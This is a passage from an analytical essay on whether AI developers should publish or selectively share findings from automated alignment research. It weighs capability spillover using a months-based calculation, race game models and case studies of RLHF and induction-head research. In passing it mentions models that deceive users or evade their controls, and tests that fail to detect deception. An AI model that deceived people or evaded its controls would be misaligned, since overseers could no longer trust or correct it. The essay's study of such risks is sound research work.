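Gao, the OpenAI researcher, sympathized with the post's caution but thought following its advice would substantially hurt alignment. He argued that ideas that greatly improve capabilities are hard to find, and that researchers ignore most suggestions unless strong evidence or a respected colleague supports them. The value, in his view, lies in knowing which ideas are correct. This is a persuasive defense of a person who posts a speculative idea, but it applies less well to an automated researcher, which can test its ideas and attach the results.

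Casper questioned whether researchers should produce secrets of this kind at all. He thought that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it, because others can still misuse or copy it. Researchers can usually choose a more clearly beneficial project. He saw some value in helping more cautious developers compete, but he wanted the people doing risky work to have no stake in any profits from it. No frontier company meets that condition, since each would profit from any capability gain its automated researcher found. A developer could partly follow Casper's advice by keeping the system away from topics with obvious commercial uses, although developers can't always predict what an experiment will reveal.

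### Sharing with some rivals and not others

Another weakness of a closed research community is that its findings can't make frontier models safer unless the developers who train those models learn of and apply them. Karnofsky's proposal, which he calls selective information sharing, therefore includes some rivals in the trusted circle.

In his scenario, the leading company, Magma, works with a monitoring body, which might be a private nonprofit or an international agency backed by a treaty. The body tracks advanced AI projects, encourages good safety and security practices, and passes on useful safety information. If it has enough authority, it can also censure dangerous projects or shut them down. Magma and the monitoring body would share more with cautious developers than with incautious ones.

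Karnofsky would decide how widely to share information based on its content. He would release warnings about the sources of misalignment widely and keep the weights of a powerful but unaligned model from anyone who might deploy it. He expects many findings to fall in between, because knowledge of how to avoid misaligned AI often overlaps with knowledge of how to build powerful AI. Magma would decide case by case whether to share such findings privately with cautious competitors.

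In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union, its adversary, basic designs for Permissive Action Links, which prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, this was possible because both countries clearly benefited from preventing accidental escalation, and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. An alignment method that works only because of how a particular model was trained would be much harder to explain safely.

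The same paper separates two ways in which shared safety research can backfire. It can advance the global capability frontier, or it can help one rival catch up with the leader. A training trick that everyone can use at once may advance the frontier without changing the leader's position much, while an explanation that fills a gap in one rival's knowledge helps that rival catch up. The paper considers verification mechanisms and shared protocols to be suitable research areas for cooperation between geopolitical rivals.

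Some topics need to be split into work that can be shared and work that should stay within a trusted circle. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats some research on testing for dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a system could be sensitive to share. The two are hard to separate in practice because an evaluator needs strong elicitation methods to be sure that a model can't help build a weapon, and a rival could use the same methods to get more work out of a model it already owns.

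### Who counts as cautious

Karnofsky leaves open how Magma would decide which developers are cautious enough. One critic of the LessWrong post doubted that anyone could define "trusted alignment researchers" in a principled way that didn't simply favor whoever chose the definition. A company that considers itself responsible will tend to consider its allies responsible too.

The nearest thing to a trusted circle today is OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three of the largest competitors in AI. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported in September that the companies had been discussing safety for several weeks. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, compared this to cooperation among airlines, but InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) noted that he gave no details of what the companies were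 sharing. They are also among the developers best able to turn an alignment finding into a more capable model, so sharing within the circle carries much of the risk that the circle is meant to avoid.

A circle of careful companies also excludes many of the developers that most need help, since those most likely to release an unsafe system may be outside it. Karnofsky suggests giving outsiders whatever is mainly useful for safety, but they would still lack the dual-use findings, which may lower the alignment tax most.

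Companies can also become less cautious. Anthropic, for example, has already dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. If one company shares a finding with another that later becomes less careful, the first company can't take the finding back.

The law may limit what members share. Lawyers have warned that coordination among the large laboratories could count as restricting output, which would violate American antitrust law. Amodei has suggested that the government consider an exemption for safety cooperation, while Lehane thinks companies don't need one. A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would create a narrow exemption for information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. As Claims Journal describes it, the bill might cover a warning that a model had evaded its controls, but would less clearly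 cover a new training method that prevents such evasion.

### Checking a promise not to use an idea

Soares's community and Karnofsky's circle both depend on members keeping promises. Participants in the 2023 discussions suggested central lists of trusted people, private forums with different security levels, and documents in which readers promise not to use the work to advance capabilities without permission. Some of these agreements would be legally binding and others would rely on honor.

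A promise not to use an idea is much harder to check than a promise not to pass it on. Suppose a laboratory reads a confidential explanation of why models lose track of long tasks and promises not to use it. If its next model is much better at long tasks, the laboratory may have broken its promise, or its engineers may have found the same answer independently. Even an engineer who read the explanation might not know how much it influenced a later decision.

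OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly negotiating a legally binding agreement that would be easier to enforce. According to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models*, each company could test the other's commercial models through a programming interface, provided neither keeps the other's data. An auditor could at least look for stored data. But the agreement concerns models already on sale, and it would not control what a tester learned from seeing how a competitor's model fails.

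An outside body could investigate suspected violations, as Karnofsky's monitoring agency would. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. Such a body could make testing more consistent, but if its members control it, it will be a weak check on their promises to each other.

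Developers could also make it less profitable to break a promise. Karnofsky suggests that competitors might hold equity in Magma, and Bostrom similarly suggests cross-holdings of stock. A rival that expects to gain from the leader's success has less reason to overtake it with borrowed research. But shared ownership would increase the concern about competition law, and it would not restrain a rival that wanted military power or prestige more than money.

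### What secrecy does to the research

Closed research loses some outside checking, and Bostrom explains why this may hurt safety more than capabilities. Developers get frequent, objective feedback on whether a system is more capable but much less on whether it is safe, so optimism can more easily distort their judgment of safety. Outsiders can correct that bias, unless the trusted circle admits only people who share it.

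Secrecy also prevents research tools from improving through use. One participant in the 2023 debate compared interpretability to software libraries such as PyTorch, which engineers use to build neural networks. Thousands of people have improved these libraries by reporting faults, adding small features and rewriting parts that didn't work. He thought interpretability might progress in much the same way. He would rather have capabilities arrive six months sooner, with everyone able to inspect their models easily, than have them arrive later with nobody having the tools.

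This argument is strongest for tools that need many small improvements, and weaker if alignment depends on a single theoretical insight, which a small group might develop in private. The open tools would also have to be good enough to reveal dangerous behavior. Otherwise, the six months of preparation would have gone to helping engineers improve products.

Developers may be able to keep a method secret while letting outsiders check the evidence for it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four levels of disclosure and compares AI companies to drug companies, which publish trial plans and data on side effects but not how they make the drug. An AI laboratory could likewise reveal how it planned an experiment, which tests the model failed and how it analyzed the results, while keeping the training procedure private.

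That approach works well for a claim that a particular model rarely deceives its users, because outsiders can check the tests without knowing how the developer trained the model. It works less well for interpretability. To show that a tool has found the source of a model's deception, researchers may have to explain what the tool measures and how the model works, and a rival could learn from both. Researchers may then have to rely on confidential audits instead of publishing.

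### A convenient reason for secrecy

Companies face suspicion about their motives when they call for stricter safety, as well as when they withhold findings. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, has argued that such calls could help the leading laboratories stay ahead by letting them set the rules for everyone else, InfoCom reported. In June 2026, Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* that Amodei's proposals for mandatory testing would bring new accusations of this kind against Anthropic. Gomez also has a commercial interest in the dispute, because Cohere competes with the laboratories he criticizes.

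Campaigns against distillation show how closely safety and commercial motives can overlap. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, to detect Chinese companies that copy their models. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports concerns that copies could lack safeguards against helping users create a deadly pathogen, and a US estimate that unauthorized distillation costs American laboratories billions of dollars in profit each year. Either reason would be enough for the companies to cooperate, so their cooperation is little evidence of which one matters more to them.

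The argument from the lead has the same problem, because a careful developer and a greedy one would both try to stay ahead and keep their best findings private. How they handle their other findings can help tell them apart. A developer with no commercial motive for secrecy would quickly release techniques that make models safer without making them more capable, including to rivals outside its circle. It would also use the time its lead gave it, for example by delaying a release until its automated researcher had finished the safety work. Outsiders can see whether a company does these things without reading the findings it withholds.

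## When a released finding does more harm than good

Both sides of the dispute over publication accept that an alignment finding can make a rival both safer and more capable. They disagree mostly about the size of these effects, such as how much safety work a finding saves and how much it speeds up the rival's next model. Putting numbers on these effects shows which facts are still needed to settle the dispute.

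### Counting in months

Carlsmith describes a developer's task as keeping its capability frontier within its safety range. The frontier is the most powerful system the developer has built or deployed so far, and the range extends up to the most powerful system it could build and deploy safely. Safety research extends the range and reduces the resources needed for safe development at levels the range already covers. Carlsmith compares the task to exploring a dark cave where some surfaces carry a slime that releases poison gas when touched. Safety research is a lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a flashlight for spotting it, and capability restraint is the explorers' willingness to stand still until the slime is gone.

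Capability has no natural unit, so it is easier to compare a finding's effects on a rival's frontier and safety range in months. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival is 8 months from building a system that would be dangerous without more safety work, and that making the system safe requires 12 months of such work. At its present pace, the rival will reach the dangerous level 4 months before it is ready, so its shortfall is 4 months.

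Suppose that a finding saves the rival s months of safety work and brings the dangerous system c months closer. The rival may not use the finding for both purposes, so let p be the chance that it adopts the safety use and q the chance that it adopts the capability use. On average, release takes p × s months off the shortfall and adds q × c months to it. Release therefore narrows the shortfall when

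p × s > q × c

| Finding | s | p | c | q | Shortfall after release, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability tool | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 4 − 1.5 + 0.9 = 3.4 |
| Training recipe | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.9 | 4 − 0.5 + 1.8 = 5.3 |
| Same recipe, if the rival would find it in half a month | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 4 − 0.25 + 0.45 = 4.2 |

In the example, q is larger than p because a more capable model earns money. With these chances, a finding does more harm than good unless it saves at least 1.8 months of safety work for every month of capability work it saves.

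Independent discovery limits the effect of any release. A rival that would have found the training recipe in half a month gains at most half a month by reading it today, so neither s nor c can exceed 0.5. Publishing the recipe then does little more harm than keeping it secret. Under the same limit, the interpretability tool would also have a shortfall of 4.2 months, because s and c would be equal and the rival is more likely to adopt the capability use.

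However, a rival may not discover both uses at the same time. Its engineers might build a similar tool within half a month to find programming faults, but never think to use it to look for deception. Publication would then save the full 3 months of safety work while speeding up capabilities by only half a month, and the expected shortfall would fall to 2.95 months. Early publication is therefore most attractive when rivals are about to find the profitable use but would miss the safety use.

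The leader has to repeat this calculation for each rival. If a careless developer has a 20% chance of using the tool for safety, releasing the tool raises that developer's shortfall from 4 months to 4.3. At a 30% chance, releasing it leaves the shortfall unchanged. This is one reason to share some findings only with cautious developers, as Karnofsky proposes.

Averages can also hide bad outcomes. If the rival's two decisions are independent, there is a 45% chance that it uses the tool only for capabilities and ends up 5 months short, and a 45% chance that it uses it for both capabilities and safety and ends up 2 months short. No outcome closes the gap. Releasing the tool is worthwhile only if unfinished safety work still makes the rival's system somewhat safer, or if later findings can make up the remaining months.

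The sum also treats safety work and capability speed-ups as separate, although they may be linked. *Against racing to AGI* describes an argument made by supporters of racing that alignment progress depends on frontier progress. Researchers need powerful models to study, because results from weaker ones may not carry over, and they may later need those models as research assistants. Suppose that every month of capability speed-up also brings safety work forward by half a month. The training recipe would then still add to the shortfall, but by 0.9 months instead of 1.8, for a total of 4.4 months.

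### What a shorter lead costs the leader

Releasing a finding that brings a rival one month closer to the dangerous level usually also shortens the leader's lead by a month, because the leader already has the finding. On average, releasing the interpretability tool shortens the lead by 0.9 months, and releasing the recipe shortens it by 1.8 months.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith uses "burning a lead" to mean slowing down to work on safety without falling behind. A developer can keep its lead as long as it matches its rivals' pace and leaks nothing. Once it stops to work on safety, it has only the length of that lead before its rivals catch up.

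An automated researcher can do a lot of work in that time. Suppose the leader trained its model for a year on a quarter of the AI chips that existed in early 2023, then stopped training and used the same chips to run copies of the model. Together the copies would produce about 23 million tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. If 100 tokens contribute as much to alignment as one second of a person's research, the copies would match the output of 230,000 people working around the clock.

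They also think faster, which matters for research where each step depends on the one before. If ten copies work in parallel to replace one person, and each writes 50 tokens a second, together they work five times as fast as the person. People work about eight hours a day and the copies never stop, which triples the advantage. A month of lead then contains about 15 months of sequential research. By this measure, the leader loses more than 13 months of sequential research by releasing the interpretability tool, and 27 months by releasing the recipe.

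These figures depend heavily on the rate of 100 tokens for each second of human work, which is a guess. If the copies needed 1,000 tokens, they would do a tenth as much. People may also have to check the results, in which case the number and speed of the checkers would limit progress. On the other hand, a developer could run many more copies of a later model trained on far more chips. If someone stole the model, the lead could end at once, whatever the leader had chosen to publish.

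The leader's loss can outweigh the rival's gain. Releasing the interpretability tool narrows the rival's shortfall by 0.6 months but leaves the leader 0.9 fewer months for research. If the leader would have used that time to find and publish an alignment method that needs few resources, withholding the tool for a while could leave the rival safer too. If the time would have gone to the leader's next product, only the effect on the rival counts.

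Carlsmith also considers a developer that drops out of the race but continues to supply safety research as a public good. It has no lead to protect, so it can decide what to publish based only on the effect on others. It can also devote more of its resources to safety, but its own models gradually fall behind the ones it is trying to make safe.

### A game in which the leader pauses

The value of a lead depends on whether the leader would stop developing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study when firms that care only about profit would stop. In their game, two firms each choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate slower than full speed. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster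 that would permanently end their profits. This risk stays the same or grows as that firm moves further above the threshold. Each firm earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's does.

In the strategy Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the firm that is behind always develops at full speed. The leader races to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then pauses until the threshold or the other firm catches up. The leader may pause immediately, or never pause if safety is too far behind. Once the firms are level, if they aren't too far above the threshold, they both wait for it to catch up and then advance at its pace.

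When racing poses little danger, pacing collapses because either firm can profit by abandoning it. When the danger is high, racing can't last, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. In between, the firms may settle into either pattern, and neither firm can shift them to the other pattern just by changing its own speed.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because racing gains a firm less extra growth when the safe pace is already close to full speed. Suppose the risk of disaster is constant above the threshold, and a firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 with its own capability and shrinks at a rate of 1 with its rival's. If the threshold rises at half of full speed, pacing can't last when the hazard rate (the chance of disaster per unit of time) is below 0.5, and racing can't last when it is above 1. If the threshold rises at nine-tenths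 of full speed, those limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2. At a hazard rate of 0.3, firms therefore race in the first case and pace in the second.

This result favors publishing research that raises the threshold. But neither firm in the game can raise it, while an automated alignment researcher is meant to do so. If the leader's findings could raise the threshold and also help the follower catch up, the effect of publication would be harder to predict. When the follower has almost caught up, the leader has less of a lead to lose by pausing. If the firms would then pace together, spillover might encourage the leader to stop. If the follower would race on after drawing level, spillover would only shorten the safe interval that the leader could gain by pausing. A leader might also do less safety research, or keep it private, once it realized that the research was helping its competitor.

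The game also has only one safety threshold, and the danger depends only on how far the leading firm is above it. A careless follower therefore adds no risk until it overtakes the leader. The calculation in months gives each developer its own safety range, so a rival can be dangerous while it is still behind. That seems closer to what worries people who want to restrict publication.

When the firms could settle into either pattern, expectations matter as much as ability. Carlsmith gives an example with two countries. Each puts the risk of extinction from a rush to build superintelligence at 50% if it gets there first and 60% if the other does, but at only 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects the other to rush has a reason to rush too, but one that expects restraint may prefer to hold back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate.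 It differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

Secrecy can undermine these expectations. Fudenberg and Koh consider a delay between developing a model and deploying it, during which a rival can't see the progress. If safety rises at half of full speed and the delay is six months, a firm that secretly stops pacing can build a lead worth three months of full-speed development before anyone notices. At intermediate levels of danger, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. A laboratory that withholds its findings may also be hiding how advanced its models are. Outside evaluators working in the laboratory could report how capable its models are without revealing dangerous methods.

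In at least one model of an AI race, greater danger doesn't restrain developers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) analyzes a race to AGI in which the winner takes almost everything and a catastrophe ruins both players, whoever causes it. A player would lose just as much in a catastrophe whether it or its rival deployed first, so the size of that loss doesn't affect its choice between the two. Players deploy even when the expected return is negative, and a worse catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which they do.

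The difference arises because a leader that pauses in Fudenberg and Koh's game limits the danger and keeps earning profits after its rival draws level, whereas a player that waits in Tan's race faces the same catastrophe and also loses the prize. A published warning about misalignment might therefore slow companies that expect to share a market, but would do little to slow those that expect only one winner.

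### When safety gains pay for more speed

The calculation in months depends on a rival keeping the same pace after safety becomes easier to achieve. The rival may instead respond by taking more risk, which economists call risk compensation.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies this response using a model of three competing laboratories. In the starting scenario, each devotes half its computing power to capability research. They take 18 months to advance from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% risk of catastrophe along the way. These figures are assumptions, not estimates of the real risk.

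In Gan's model, if safety research becomes 25% more productive and the laboratories keep their pace, the risk falls from 75% to 63%. But the laboratories respond by increasing capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements in safety research that Gan tested, racing faster cancelled between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk.

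Each laboratory weighs the danger that another month of delay would remove against the commercial prize for arriving early. It counts only its own share of the danger but the whole benefit of a better chance at the prize. Better safety research leaves less danger for the extra month to remove, so delay becomes less attractive.

Laboratories can respond in the opposite way when safety research is weak. If safety research is three-quarters as productive as it was originally, waiting accomplishes so little that the laboratories put 95% of their computing power into capability research, and the risk is 89%. Restoring the original productivity makes some delay worthwhile and brings the share spent on capability research back to 50%. An early safety advance might therefore slow a race even if later ones speed it up.

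Losing 30% of the expected safety gain would erase most of the net benefit of releasing the interpretability tool. The gain would fall from 1.5 months to 1.05, only slightly more than the 0.9 months of capability speed-up, and the shortfall would be 3.85 months instead of 3.4. This is only a rough guide, because Gan's percentages measure the risk of catastrophe, not months of work. But it suggests that a leader should release a finding only if it passes the test by a comfortable margin.

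Gan also concludes that complete openness would slow the race. If every laboratory published every capability finding immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger that its own research added. The laboratories would then slow to the pace they would choose together, taking 69 months instead of 18. A leader that publishes alone can't expect this result, because its rivals can combine its findings with their own private work. Gan acknowledges that delayed releases, private research and foreign rivals would weaken the effect.

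A rival's position in the race may also influence how much risk it takes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also reacted to their opponent's last move. If companies behave the same way, withholding a finding could make a rival that is far behind more reckless. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, however, some lagging states hold back until they catch up. The experiment measured people's choices in a simplified game, so it is weak evidence about how a large company would decide.

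Helping a slightly more careful rival can backfire too. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models developers that compete while deciding how much to spend on safety. Subsidizing a developer typically improves overall safety if that developer considers safety much harder to achieve than its competitors do, but often reduces it if the developer is only somewhat more concerned. Like a subsidy for computing power, a shared finding can lower a developer's costs and change how its competitors respond. Members of a trusted circle may therefore need to be much more cautious than outsiders.

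### What the sum leaves out

An average is a poor guide when a few findings have most of the effect. Suppose nineteen out of twenty findings each speed up a rival by 0.1 months and the twentieth does so by 6 months. The average is about 0.4 months, and three-quarters of it comes from that one finding. A laboratory that has published only the other nineteen will underestimate the average harm by a factor of four and will have no practice in recognizing the exception. Safety benefits may be just as uneven, so a laboratory that keeps everything secret could withhold the one method that would have done the most good.

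Researchers can't reliably estimate some safety work in months. They may not know whether a theoretical problem will take one year or ten, or whether it has a solution. In that case, an estimate of 12 months is falsely precise, and so is any claim that a finding has saved 3 months.

Warnings are another awkward case. Suppose a paper shows that a common test fails to detect deception, and the rival learns that it needs 18 months of safety work, not 12. Its shortfall was 10 months all along, although it appears to have grown from 4. The rival is better off knowing this, especially if it slows down as a result. In Carlsmith's terms, the paper has improved risk evaluation without extending the safety range.

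Carlsmith acknowledges that his two levels simplify the problem. Capability has many dimensions, and a finding might make a model safe to use for programming but not for running a company. A developer that knows how to build a system safely may still choose a cheaper, unsafe method. The chance p partly accounts for this, but a single number can't show whether the rival would apply a safety method properly or only well enough to advertise it.

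There may also be no point at which safety work is finished. In Gan's model, each month of safety research at the starting rate reduces the danger at every later stage by about 8%, so even a rival that never makes up its shortfall benefits from doing more safety research. If safety instead depends on solving one essential problem, a rival that stops just short may be little better off than one that never started.

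Even so, the sum helps identify three factual questions a developer needs to answer before it publishes. How much have alignment findings sped up capabilities (c) compared with the safety work they saved (s)? Does that ratio change when an AI system does the research? How likely are rivals to adopt each use of a finding, and how soon would they discover it themselves?

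## What human alignment research has done for capabilities

Past human research provides some evidence of how much alignment findings speed up capabilities progress. The best-known cases are RLHF, the discovery of induction heads in language models, and grading a model's reasoning step by step. Judging each case means asking what the researchers wanted, how engineers used the finding, and how soon somebody else would have made it.

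### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 because he thought more ambitious alignment methods would need it first. He defends that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, where he argues that the simplest plausible way to align a model is to have people rate its actions and train it to act in ways they rate highly. He expected simple versions to have problems, because consequences are hard to judge and a model might behave well until it could do serious harm. But most machine-learning researchers he had talked to before 2017 thought training on expensive human ratings was impractical, so they took no interest in how it might fail. He hoped a working version would encourage people to look for fixes.

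The method first worked in 2017, on simulated robots and Atari games. An early attempt with language models that year didn't look promising enough to scale up. A larger team under Geoffrey Irving completed a first language-model version in 2019, and Christiano's team then refined it until it seemed ready for use in products.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 to follow instructions in three steps. First, they hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate those examples. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

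OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train InstructGPT. Contractors who compared the models' answers preferred those of the smallest InstructGPT to those of the full-sized GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. The reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for the requests OpenAI's customers were making, RLHF improved helpfulness more than making the model a hundred times larger.

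These preferences show that the model had become more useful, but not that it knew more or reasoned better. RLHF lowered GPT-3's scores on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, and the team recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original kind of training back in. RLHF mainly made GPT-3's existing abilities easier to use.

The safety gains were uneven. On tasks that required the model to use only the text it had been given, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful, but no fewer without that instruction. When instructed to produce toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3, because a model that follows instructions better also follows harmful ones better.

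### How much ChatGPT owed to RLHF

OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, argued that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities about as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have. He thought it had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He credited RLHF with at least half of this effect because he considered RLHF the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

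Christiano disagreed. He pointed out that OpenAI had greatly improved the underlying model since GPT-3. It had also designed ChatGPT for conversation and made it easy for the public to try, so many people discovered all at once how good language models had become. He thought OpenAI could have achieved a very similar effect by training the model to imitate good conversations, without reinforcement learning.

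Two earlier OpenAI models allow a rough comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and trained text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning with a reward model. Christiano had seen only modest differences between them, and one regular user said the big improvement came earlier, between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002. That suggests the reinforcement learning added little. But text-davinci-002 had already learned from human ratings, so the comparison doesn't show that a company could have managed without human feedback. OpenAI had also changed the underlying model between GPT-3 and text-davinci-002, so it is hard to tell how much of the earlier improvement came from human feedback.

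Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which was notorious for its hostile behavior. Another commenter had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, RLHF had made the difference between a product a company could sell and one it couldn't. A third participant added that average scores on ordinary tests reveal little about how a chatbot will respond to people trying to provoke it. The evidence depends on a guess about Microsoft's methods, but it points to a difficulty in separating alignment gains from capability gains, since companies and people concerned about safety both want chatbots that don't abuse customers.

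They also disagreed about whether someone else would have developed RLHF. Christiano thought John Schulman's team, which he believed had built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good without Christiano's earlier work. Habryka replied that Schulman was himself motivated by safety. Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams at organizations with no connection to Christiano, and said the only other laboratory to have built its own system before ChatGPT was Anthropic, where many staff came from OpenAI.

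Christiano's and Habryka's estimates of the total effect are closer than their argument suggests. Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner. He estimated that the release of ChatGPT, whatever its causes, sped up AI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly toward AGI than most AI investment does. If RLHF deserves half the credit for ChatGPT, Habryka's estimate implies that RLHF sped up AI by four to eight weeks.

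Both estimates depend on Habryka's figure of $200 billion to $500 billion for total AI investment in 2023. Another commenter thought this was far too high. If that is right, $10 billion would be a larger share of the total and the acceleration might be greater.

Christiano initially objected that if people credited every important product and decision with effects this large, the total would exceed all the variation in AI investment. He later noticed that this overlooks how independent effects partly cancel out. A hundred of them, each shifting investment up or down by $10 billion, would typically shift the total by only about $100 billion. A large estimate for ChatGPT therefore isn't absurd just because many other events could have had effects of similar size.

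Christiano argued that RLHF benefits safety mostly through the later research it supports. He thought researchers needed a basic working method before they could study how it fails or develop better methods, and that many proposals for supervising more advanced AI use the same components. He also argued that delaying RLHF would have achieved less than it seems, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then rushed to catch up.

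The objection to his own work that he found most convincing was that alignment researchers could perhaps have worked on something else until other people developed RLHF for commercial reasons. He had expected more advanced methods, such as having AI systems debate each other, to start working on fairly small language models, but they turned out to need models about a hundred times larger. By this account, RLHF improved products right away, while some of the safety research it was meant to support had to wait for more capable models.

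### Induction heads and cheaper language models

Interpretability research has influenced capabilities less directly. Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied induction heads, parts of a language model that look for an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that the word after it will come next. Once a text has mentioned "Harry Potter", for example, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears. They wanted to explain how models learn from the text in their prompts.

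Engineers used this explanation in looking for models that need less computing. Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare each token with every earlier one. Doubling the length of the text takes about four times as much computing. State space models avoid these comparisons by keeping a running summary of the text, but early versions were worse at language than transformers.

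To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, tested small models on two tasks related to induction heads. The first was to recall which symbol had followed a special marker earlier in a sequence. An attention model scored 100%, while two existing state space models scored 35.6% and 6.8%. The second was to remember several pairs of symbols and give the partner of one of them. The attention model again scored 100%, and the state space models scored 86% and 78%.

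Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs were poor at remembering what came after a particular token and at comparing tokens across a sequence. They designed a layer, H3, to do both. It holds recent tokens in short-term memory, stores selected information for longer, and multiplies signals together to check for matches. H3 scored at least 99.8% on both tasks.

The improvement carried over to ordinary text. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. The older state space models scored 24.9 and 24.0, H3 scored 21.0, and a transformer of similar size scored 20.6. A version of H3 with two attention layers beat the transformer with a score of 19.6.

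H3 explains only part of that last result. Adding two attention layers to an older state space model reduced its perplexity from 24.0 to 19.8, only 0.2 points above the H3 version with attention. The new layer made a large difference only when the model had no attention. Fu and colleagues also made H3 faster with an algorithm that was better suited to the hardware and unrelated to induction heads.

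It is also unclear whether Fu and colleagues needed the induction-head research. Researchers had used simple memory tests before, including the one with pairs of symbols, so someone studying the weaknesses of state space models might have arrived at a similar design. The interpretability work probably helped Fu and colleagues choose what to test, but that contributed much less than inventing the architecture.

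Hyena's designers, who built on H3, gave interpretability more credit. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* quotes their acknowledgment that the work "would not have been possible" without inspiring research of this kind. The acknowledgment may be generous, though, and it doesn't show how long the same design would have taken without that research. The case study expected that neither H3 nor Hyena would become the best available architecture or bring advanced AI much closer. One commenter knew of no capability advance credited to interpretability that had contributed to a state-of-the-art model.

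That reassurance weakened with the release of Mamba, a related design that adjusts how much it remembers based on its input. It learned as efficiently as modern transformers and produced text with much less computation. Its designers also cited interpretability research as an inspiration, although the central idea came from elsewhere. Unlike a transformer, Mamba has a fixed-size memory, so it can't copy arbitrarily long passages. Designs such as StripedHyena and Griffin combine similar layers with attention to reduce this weakness.

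The commenter on the case study had also warned against being too reassured by the earlier failures. Most proposed capability advances don't last, whatever inspired them, so a few failures are weak evidence about whether interpretability research advances capabilities.

### Other uses of interpretability

Research on induction heads influenced capabilities indirectly, by giving engineers a reason to look for a new design without supplying the design itself. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* distinguishes this kind of motivation from direct insight, where an attempt to make a network more interpretable also makes it more capable, and reports no examples of direct insight.

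Researchers can improve a model by studying how an existing one works. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, cites a 2013 case in which Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to trace an image classifier's decisions and used it to find a state-of-the-art design. He also counts the better state space models as a success for interpretability. More recently, researchers have made language models faster by finding which parts of a network are inactive for a given input and which tokens attract attention regardless of their meaning.

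Interpretability has also produced safety techniques. Researchers can change a model's behavior by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity as it runs. One such method, which aims to make models more truthful, grew out of research on a model that played the board game Othello. However, a commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* believed that far more papers used interpretability for capabilities than for alignment, though he gave no count.

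He thought this was because much of the research was exploratory. Work on how transformers operate in general can help anyone who builds them, while work on what a model values is more likely to help alignment in particular. He therefore recommended narrower projects. Others replied that it was unfair to judge ambitious research by whether it had already solved a specific problem, and that narrow projects could miss dangers nobody knew to look for. Narrower projects may reduce capability spillover, but they also make an important safety discovery less likely.

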